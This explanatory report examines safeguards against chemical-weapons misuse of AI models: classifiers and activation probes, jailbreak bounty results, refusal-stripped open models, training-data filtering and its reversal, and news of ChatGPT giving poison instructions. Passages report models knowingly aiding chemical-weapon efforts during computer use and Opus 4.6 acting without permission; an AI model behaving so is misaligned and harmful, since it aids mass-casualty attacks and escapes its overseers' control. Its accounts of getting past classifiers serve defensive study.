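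A helpful-only model then writes thousands of requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals from the answers. Software translates and rewords the examples so that the classifier doesn't learn to recognize only one phrasing, and adds known jailbreaks. The researchers also mix in a large pool of harmless requests. Without those requests and the list of permitted topics, the classifier would tend to block anything that mentioned a dangerous chemical.

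The classifier is itself a language model. For each example it gives a probability p that the exchange is harmful, and training reduces a penalty of

−log p if the example is harmful, and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless.

Using natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 on a harmful example and about 2.3 on a harmless one. Over many examples, the classifier learns a boundary that fits cases nobody wrote a rule for. To move the boundary, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and train again.

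A classifier may learn a different boundary from the one in its rules. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained open-weight models on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, with instructions to flag only cyber harm. The models also began to flag conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this but slightly reduced accuracy. A chemical weapons classifier with the same tendency could block pesticide or drug chemistry that its rules allow. Developers could not predict this from the rules, so they have to measure false refusals on real questions from chemists.

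### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, whose results are easy to confuse. One was a prototype built to be as hard to beat as possible, and it refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The company invited 405 people to attack this prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody got it to answer all ten prohibited questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as the unrestricted model's.

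The researchers then trained a more practical version on rules about chemical weapons. With its classifiers on, the system refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, while the model alone refused 14 percent. The classifiers led to the refusal of an additional 0.38 percent of real requests on Claude's website and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. But the 95 percent comes from an automated test. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they are weak evidence about the practical version.

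Participants in a public challenge with eight questions beat a later chemical weapons classifier. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to complete all eight. The company estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. It later counted only one universal jailbreak, perhaps because a person can complete all eight questions without finding a single method that works on every one. An automatic grader told participants how each attempt had done. A real attacker would have no such grader and might not know whether an answer was any good.

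The grader awarded points for details that often appear in an unrestricted model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers from the challenge earned about 69 percent as many points as unrestricted ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make answers worse, but concedes that participants usually moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unrestricted ones. The grader compared answers only with those of the unrestricted model, so a high score doesn't mean the instructions would work.

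*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that jailbreaks weaken a model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly under normal conditions, 32.3 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. After the correction for guessing used earlier for WMDP-Chem, the share of questions it appears to know the answer to falls from about 66 percent to about 10 percent under the first jailbreak and 32 percent under the second. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

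### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a developer receives a million requests, of which 10 seek help with a chemical weapon, and that its classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless ones. (The figures are invented, though the two rates are close to published ones.) The classifier will then flag

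10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful requests and 999,990 × 0.0005 = 500 harmless ones.

The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 500) = 0.019, or about 2 percent.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged request. If the system only withholds an answer, 500 people lose one reply each, and most of them can rephrase the question. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 50 innocent customers for each guilty one. At five minutes a case, a human reviewer would spend more than 42 hours reading the flagged requests to find the nine or ten that matter. This may be part of the reason Anthropic found little to act on in its later monitoring.

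Adding a second, more careful check on flagged requests works better than making one classifier stricter about what it flags. For half of its flags to be right, a single classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, and at that setting it would probably miss many harmful ones. If the second check keeps 95 percent of the harmful requests flagged by the first and wrongly keeps 2 percent of the harmless ones, about 9 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and the reviewer has 19 cases to read instead of 510. However, the two checks together catch about 90 percent of harmful requests instead of 95.

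A second classifier can also check flagged requests before the system blocks them. If the first classifier, which uses little compute, wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless requests and its decision were final, it would block 50,000 of every million. If it only passes suspicious requests to a more accurate classifier, users whose requests are then cleared notice only a short delay. The developer can then set the first classifier to flag almost anything suspicious, and run the second, which uses more compute, on only a small part of the traffic.

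The arithmetic holds only if the two classifiers' errors are independent. If both were trained on the same examples, the second is more likely to misclassify a question that the first got wrong. For example, if the first wrongly flags a toxicologist's question as dangerous, the second may flag it too. Developers therefore gain most from combining two classifiers that make different mistakes.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. If all 500 were on requests from chemists, toxicologists and biologists, and those users sent 1 percent of all requests, 5 percent of their requests would be refused, a hundred times the average. Difficult science questions can have high refusal rates like this. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a classifier blocked 17.9 percent of a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions, and 21.5 percent after the company retrained it to resist new jailbreaks.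 Few people ask such questions, so these refusals barely change the average over all traffic.

### Reading the model's internal state

While a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. They reflect what the text so far is about, and some patterns in them are more common when the text is harmful. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

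p(harmful) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

Here the a's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ is a function that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes its activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

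Training a probe to judge an answer in progress is harder than it sounds, because people label whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with three harmless sentences, and a simple method would teach the probe that those sentences are harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and then weight the training penalty toward places where the average is already high. The weight at position t is

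weight = exp(z_t) ÷ (the sum of exp(z) over all positions),

where z is the averaged score. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the last carries more than 99 percent of the weight, and the harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange the same rule heavily penalizes any burst of suspicion. On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the resulting probe missed only about 1.4 percent of attacks, nearly as good as a much more expensive classifier. It also flagged more legitimate scientific requests than that classifier did.

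*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these false alarms to weighting that lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate the result. A single dangerous-sounding word can then determine the outcome, and experts use such words routinely. The paper's probe instead learns from the average score of the eight most suspicious stretches of text. If a pharmacist's question contains one alarming term that scores 6, and the next seven stretches score −2 each, the average is (6 − 14) ÷ 8 = −1, which counts as harmless. A request that scores 2 throughout averages 2, which counts as harmful, although its highest score is far below the pharmacist's. During training, the method also penalizes scores that fluctuate within harmless exchanges.

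He et al. tested this separately on chemical weapons. They trained the probe on artificial conversations about making, obtaining and using chemical warfare agents, and tested it on real attempts from red-teaming exercises. They used public chemistry questions and ordinary chats as harmless examples. They measured how reliably the probe scores harmful exchanges above harmless ones, giving most weight to settings with few false alarms. The new method beat the probe of Cunningham et al. by 4.0 points on Llama 3.1, 7.9 on Qwen3 and 1.6 on Gemma 2.

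All three are small open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gain might differ in a frontier model. The paper also reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, its probe caught about 36 percent more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. That rate would still mean 10,000 false alarms in a million requests. A probe at this setting is suitable for choosing which exchanges to review further, but would be a nuisance if it blocked them outright.

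### The 2026 system

The successor to the 2025 classifiers uses a probe in just this way. It reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier built from the smaller model Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The classifier reads the request and the answer together, while the 2025 system checked them separately. This matters because a reply such as "yes, the second one" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision also helps, since the probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two ordinary classifiers are.

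In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which software records what a system would have done without acting on it. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent. In a million requests, the second stage would therefore clear about 54,500 of the 55,000 it received. Their paper compares four designs:

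| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

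A serious jailbreak here is one that answers more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half of an unrestricted model's detail.

Most of the savings come from the probe. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third. Running the small one on every exchange and the larger one on 10 percent of them takes an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of exchanges reduces this to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the saving the researchers measured. The whole system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version.

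The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Anthropic correctly describes the 0.05 percent rate as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of January 2025. But the retuned version of the earlier design, shown in the table, refused only 0.073 percent, so the drop from that version is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so 0.05 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of traffic the system wrongly refuses.

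The evidence of greater resistance to jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, the 198,000 attempts against it should have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The true uncertainty is larger because attackers vary in skill and one talented person can find several jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attempts, which counts in the system's favor. However, nobody in the reward program found one for the design with a small and a larger classifier either, and experts outside the program later did, after considerable effort.

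OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts content by topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast classifier that decides whether content is "related to biology". Only content on a high-risk topic goes to a slower and more expensive check of whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges and attempts to evade the safeguards, so it can ignore most ordinary science. A topic filter is more expensive to run because it must send even students' homework in the field to the second stage, but it may be harder to fool, because recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing bad intent. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time.

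### How much of this applies to chemistry

Most tests of deployed classifiers have covered biology. The 2025 public challenge concerned chemical weapons, but Anthropic stresses that the classifiers tested were not the ones in its products. Before releasing Opus 4 that May, the company tested its product classifiers on biology. They blocked 64.6 percent of questions from the WMDP benchmark, 72.3 percent from the Virology Capabilities Test, and all of those from an internal trial about planning an attack. The company did not expect to block every benchmark question, because both benchmarks omit the most dangerous material.

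Anthropic has since raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak from $26,000 to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month take part. But in February 2026 the program's eight questions were all biological. Cunningham and colleagues trained their system on rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and report a single rate for all four, so a classifier could do well overall and still be weaker on chemistry.

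Anthropic's safety case also relies on an assumption that suits biology better. Anthropic expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries mainly about universal jailbreaks that keep working. Some invented arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of answers. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and that an attacker tries each question 20 times. The chance of getting any one answer is then

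1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

If each answer has a 64 percent chance of getting through, someone who needs three gets all of them about 26 percent of the time, while someone who needs 30 succeeds less than twice in a million tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that worked once will often work again, but the difference remains large. Danzig's remark about following a recipe suggests that a trained chemist may need only a few answers. The company acknowledges that it is less confident in its safeguards if short conversations can give significant help.

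The number of answers an attacker needs also affects how quickly a developer has to repair a weakness. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. That would frustrate someone who needed months of steady help, but someone who needed only an afternoon could wait until a jailbreak was available. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak that had circulated publicly since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025.

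In Anthropic's 2025 tests, retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Producing the new classifier took less than an hour, and testing it took another hour or two. But Anthropic reported in February that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer than expected, and that one fix was still in progress. A retrained classifier may still take days or weeks to reach customers, because someone has to confirm that it doesn't block too many legitimate users.

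### When the model operates a computer

The block rates above all come from written questions and answers, but models can now also operate a computer, using images of the screen to click, scroll and type their way through a user's task. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more vulnerable to harmful misuse in new tests of computer use. The instances included "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development", but Anthropic did not say how often they occurred.

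Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported the finding and the company's view that the risk was low but not negligible. That rating came from an assessment of what the models might do on their own, as Axios also notes, so it does not measure how much a malicious user could get from them.

Anthropic states that the tests did not assess safeguards outside the model, so a classifier might have stopped some of this help in a real product. Still, the finding shows that training a model to refuse in conversation may not be enough when it is working through a task on a screen. Anthropic saw something similar with Opus 4.6's tendency to take risky actions without permission. New instructions reduced this tendency in programming work but not in computer use.

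Classifiers may also have trouble when a model carries out tasks on a computer. They were trained on examples in which the harmful material is in the text of a request or an answer. Most of the small actions in a computer task, such as opening a page or filling in a form, look the same whatever the purpose. The purpose may be clear only from the user's original instruction or the whole series of actions. A model that can act might also help with practical parts of a project that written instructions leave to the user.

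A safeguard for computer use has to follow the whole task and intervene before an action takes effect, because stopping the model's output afterward can't undo an action such as sending an email. OpenAI designed its protections for GPT-5.6 on the principle that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it placed barriers along the whole chain. That principle suits computer use well, but OpenAI based the design on its study of threats in cybersecurity and biology, and a chemical project might have fewer steps where a safeguard could stop it.

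## Open models that refuse nothing

Classifiers, account checks and fixes for jailbreaks all depend on the developer running the model. A downloaded copy comes with none of these protections, and its owner can alter it until it no longer refuses. Some people have put such altered copies online, where anyone can get them as easily as the originals.

There is strong evidence that these helpful-only copies will answer any question about chemical weapons. Older open models probably could not give a coherent procedure, and people often offer the reassurance that these copies can't either. But there is little published evidence about this for chemistry, and it could stop being true within months.

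### Willing is not the same as correct

A test with harmful requests can measure whether a model complies and whether what it then writes is right. The chance of a usable answer is the product of the two:

P(usable answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, given that it complies).

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, model A refuses 95 and gets three of its five answers right, while model B answers all 100 and gets four right. A tester who counts only correct answers would score them 3 and 4, so they would look about equally safe. But if someone removes A's refusals and its answers stay as accurate, A will get 60 right, while B will still get four.

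The right measure for a hosted model is its compliance rate multiplied by the rate at which its answers are correct, because people use it with its safeguards on. Correctness matters far more for an open-weight model, since someone with a copy can push compliance close to 100 percent. A high refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to what an open model will eventually help people do.

The figure of 60 is only a guess. Model A may have answered the five easiest requests, or the five least harmful. Removing refusals can also damage a model, so the altered copy may be less accurate than the original. A tester has to grade the altered copy's answers to find out.

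Grading a weapon procedure for correctness is expensive because it takes a chemist with unusual knowledge, while any careful reader or another language model can recognize a refusal. This is probably why published results cover compliance so much better than correctness.

### Twelve steps

As in the earlier 20-step example, mistakes accumulate over a long procedure. If an abstract task has 12 steps, and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time with independent errors, the whole procedure is right

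0.9^12 = 0.28, or 28 percent of the time.

A grader who marked the steps one by one would give this model 90 percent, which sounds like mastery, although nearly three-quarters of its procedures would contain a mistake. At 99 percent a step, the result is

0.99^12 = 0.89, or 89 percent.

The model's score on single steps has risen by only nine points, but its chance of getting the whole procedure right has roughly tripled. Halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent raises that chance from 28 to 54 percent. Modest gains in accuracy can therefore quickly make a model that gets most steps right much more likely to get the whole procedure right, and a test of single steps would barely show the change.

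If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a beginner who asks for the procedure three times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one fully correct version, but he would not know which one it was.

The calculation underestimates the model in one respect, because it ignores the tendency of errors to cluster. A model that misunderstands a task will get several steps wrong at once. If errors clustered completely, so that each procedure was either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with 90 percent accuracy would get the whole procedure right 90 percent of the time. The true figure lies between 28 and 90 percent, and only a test on complete procedures can determine it.

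Computer security has tests of this kind. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that evaluate models, reported on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a 32-step cyberattack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 96 and 99 percent per step, and that difference of three or four percentage points would account for the whole gap.

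### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, reported the pilot run of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot included nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organization's list. Testers sent each request once, with no follow-up or jailbreak, and varied the imaginary user's stated purpose.

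The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content, so a grader who looked only for refusal wording would have counted those answers as safe. Compliance with the same technical request ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the stated purpose, which a user can invent.

Two of the 27 models were altered copies without safeguards, made by third parties. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent, which is good evidence that such models will answer.

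Many open models readily answer high-risk requests without any modification. Reflection AI gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models 398 high-risk biology requests, all of which a model should deny to ordinary users. Beam refused 64.6 percent, Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 percent. The other ten refused 35.9 percent or less, so removing their refusals would change less than one might expect.

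It is harder to tell from the pilot whether the models' answers were correct. The testers measured uplift by running automated web searches for the same material and grading how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave content accurate and detailed enough to act on.

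The accurate content included procedures for explosives, which are not chemical weapons under the Convention. Tech Against Terrorism's published figures don't separate explosives from chemical weapons, so at most nine models gave an accurate chemical weapons procedure in this test, and possibly none did.

Counting models with at least one bad answer also makes a rare failure look common. If each model had received 20 such requests (an invented figure) and had a 4 percent chance of giving excessive help on each, about 56 percent of the models, or 15 of 27, would have done so at least once. A larger set of requests would have raised the count even if no model had become more dangerous.

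The published results also omit the accuracy of the two altered models, which would test the reassurance directly. The pilot does contradict the broader belief that a compliant model produces only confident nonsense, because some current models can write an accurate procedure in a neighboring field of chemistry. That makes it more likely that they could write one for a chemical weapon, but the pilot doesn't show that they can.

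### Beam and the risk that one more model adds

Research from January 2026 found that open models trailed an unrestricted frontier model on chemical weapons tasks. In an August 2025 study, OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's own open models as dangerous as possible and concluded that the models still stayed below OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical risk. Open models have improved considerably since then, and a model can trail the best one and still be good enough to help with chemical weapons tasks.

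Reflection AI asked a different question before it released Beam, namely how much the model would add to what people could already download. This is called marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk with only the existing models.

It rated Beam's marginal risk for chemical weapons as Limited, meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Beam scored 62.4 percent on WMDP-Chem, well below GLM-5.3 (78.2 percent), GLM-5.2 (77.5 percent) and Kimi K3 (77.0 percent). An attacker who wanted the best recall of hazardous chemistry would choose one of those three, and withholding Beam would not have removed the copies people already had.

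By the same scores, open models seem to have nearly caught up on recall. The best of them, GLM-5.3, is 9 points behind Grok 4.5, which had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. Reasoning added 3 to 7 points in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, and a similar gain for GLM-5.3 could close most of the gap. Any remaining gap in chemistry between open models and the frontier is probably in longer tasks, which WMDP-Chem does not test.

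Reflection AI's baseline changes as new models are released, while OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines. Its comparison is sound for a single release but can miss small increases that add up over many. Suppose each new open model raises a beginner's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the previous best, and every developer treats anything under 3 points as immaterial. After ten releases, the chance has risen by 20 points without any developer reporting a material increase.

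A model that costs less to run can also add risk, because it makes capabilities available to more people even if they aren't new. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. This probably matters little for chemistry, because Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, and appears to have less knowledge than its rivals.

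The only trial with people in Reflection AI's report concerns biology. Ten participants without a scientific education had five hours to plan a laboratory procedure with Beam, and ten others did the same with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but nine of ten Beam users and eight of ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

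These results fit the view that beginners get little usable help from open models. They are weaker evidence about what the models know, because Reflection AI doesn't mention disabling either model's refusals. Some of the zeros could be refusals and others bad advice. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it cannot measure uplift. It included no people with some training in chemistry, for whom written help probably matters most.

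Whether governments should restrict open release became a public dispute in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has never advocated a ban and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

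Amodei's disagreement with the letter is narrower. In his post for Anthropic, he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. His example is again biological. For chemistry, a useful test would need a panel of chemists to grade whole procedures from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and to compare them against a fixed baseline. The published evidence for Beam includes no such copy, panel or baseline.

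### How long the gap lasts

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on filtering training data, cited estimates of six to twelve months. The figures may rest on different methods, so the lag has not necessarily shrunk, but either one leaves little time before open models match today's best closed ones.

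A constant lag can still allow a large change in what open models can do. Suppose that closed and open models both halve their error rate on each step every four months, that open models are four months behind, and that the task has 12 independent steps. (The rate of improvement is invented.)

| Month | Closed model, errors per step | Closed model, whole task right | Open model, errors per step | Open model, whole task right |
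|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28% | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 5% | 54% | 10% | 28% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 74% | 5% | 54% |
| 12 | 1.25% | 86% | 2.5% | 74% |

In month 0, it is fair to say that the open model cannot give a coherent procedure. A year later it usually can, even though it is still exactly four months behind the frontier. Reassuring test results for open models therefore go out of date quickly, and a developer that relies on last year's result is relying on a test of an earlier generation of models.

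Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the gap in general ability, and the gap in chemistry could be smaller or larger. The cyberattack test suggests that an open model can appear close to the frontier overall and still fall well short on a long task. Chemists rated Mythos 5 near specialist level in June 2026. If the four-month gap held for chemistry, open models would have matched it by about October, but no published trial with chemists shows whether they did.

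The lag between closed and open models also limits how long safeguards on hosted models are useful. A classifier may keep people from getting a certain level of help from a closed model, but only until an open model offers the same help without a classifier. Chemical suppliers, cloud laboratories and police can use that time to prepare. Once the open model is released, nobody can recall the copies, so a longer-lasting safeguard has to limit what the model itself knows.

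### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Developers can filter training data to try to keep a model from learning how to make chemical weapons, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. Before training, a classifier scores each document for chemical weapons content, and the developer removes those scoring above a chosen limit. If filtering works, an open model may still try to answer every question, but its answers about making chemical weapons should be wrong because the developer deliberately kept that knowledge out.

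Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested this at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and gave both the same number of examples. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Since guessing alone would give 25 percent, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

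(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, programming and prose did not fall significantly, which is encouraging because a clumsy filter would damage those abilities. But the unfiltered model was already weak. Its score, corrected for guessing, was about 12 percent, and filtering reduced this to about 8 percent. With the same correction, Grok 4.5 scores roughly 80 percent on the chemistry part. It is unknown whether filtering would also cut that score by a third, and Chen and colleagues report no separate result for chemistry.

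The classifier that did best on labeled examples took too much compute to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used it to double-check the documents that a less demanding one had flagged. Filtering with both did not reduce the model's hazardous knowledge, and its score on that measure rose slightly. They suspect this is because real documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to test the classifiers. A developer thus can't infer from a classifier's test score how much hazardous knowledge the resulting model will have.

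O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied whether such ignorance persists after tampering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and filtered for biology only. Their software first searched each document for listed terms, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to need further review. A small classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8 percent of the collection.

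The researchers also made the test harder to pass by guessing. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance there, and their other abilities showed no apparent loss.

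The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after the researchers retrained them on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the competing methods.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to do a little retraining could probably do more. They think collecting good training material would be harder. The WMDP team put the cost of its datasets and tests at more than $200,000, and those leave out the most sensitive information.

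Filtering has a more serious weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well, and a model that can search the web can find such passages itself. They argue that this adds limited uplift because the user could have searched directly. That repeats the "already online" objection and leaves out the help a model can give as a tutor. Another method, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous material, made the models worse at using such passages. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no defense held up when the researchers combined their attacks.

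The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats, hoping errors would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the invented text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Newer methods, and whether any of this works for chemistry

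A filter depends on someone labeling hazardous text correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little mislabeled text could give them a dangerous capability. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 relevant documents and a filter catches 99 percent. A model that needs 5,000 documents to learn the subject won't learn it from the remaining 1,000, but a later model that needs only 500 will.

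Developers can instead let the model learn the material but confine that knowledge to a part they can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, mainly changes the virology module and sometimes changes nothing else. Deleting the module afterward removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

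In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting the modules removed knowledge of four subjects nearly as well as leaving the relevant text out of training, and the model resisted retraining meant to restore that knowledge. The method takes one training run, while filtering takes a separate run for each combination of subjects. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one run gives 16 possible versions. A developer could therefore host the complete model for approved laboratories and publish the weights of a version with every sensitive module deleted. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text, their method isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did.

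In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing knowledge of a subject became more effective as the models got larger. But effectiveness was measured relative to a complete model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The trend is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker cares about the absolute level.

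The main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist programming, but not chemistry. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says that nobody has tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model. It also says that the tests measured how well the models predict text, not what they could do for a user, and that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

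Chemical weapons may be a hard case for filtering because weapons chemistry overlaps heavily with civilian chemistry, whereas virology is a fairly distinct specialty with its own vocabulary. A broad filter would probably make a model worse at drug and pesticide chemistry, and a narrow one would leave in much of what the model needs to work out what was removed. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues measured this tradeoff for chemical weapons alone.

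Filtering could still help even if the model kept some of the knowledge, because small losses in accuracy compound over many steps, just as small gains do. If filtering lowered accuracy from 97 to 90 percent per step, the model would get a 12-step procedure entirely right 28 percent of the time instead of 69. A user could reverse this loss by supplying the missing text.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and that a lasting solution would have to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material that someone gives it. In his view, that requires new science more than scaling up known techniques.

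It is hard to tell how much filtering developers already do. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, another of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that companies disclose almost nothing about this filtering. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training text for sexual content and personal information, and says it will add filters tailored to individual harms in future models.

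## What has been seen in actual use

Safeguard tests measure how a model responds to people trying to get around its safeguards. Ordinary customers ask different things for different reasons, and only reports from actual use can show how models answer them. Journalists and developers have both published such reports. Most concern biology, a few concern toxins, which fall under both biology and chemistry, and hardly any concern chemical weapons alone.

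### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had given some users detailed instructions for poisons and biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), hundreds of people around the world had asked for such instructions, and OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, and outside researchers. People familiar with the matter said that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

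Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, adds that some answers were simple enough for a person with only high-school biology to follow. A procedure that is easy to read may still be hard to carry out. The investigation is good evidence that a deployed model will sometimes give such instructions to an ordinary user. It is weaker evidence that the instructions would work, because the reviewers judged them only by reading them and the published accounts give no figure for how many of the hundreds of users received an accurate answer.

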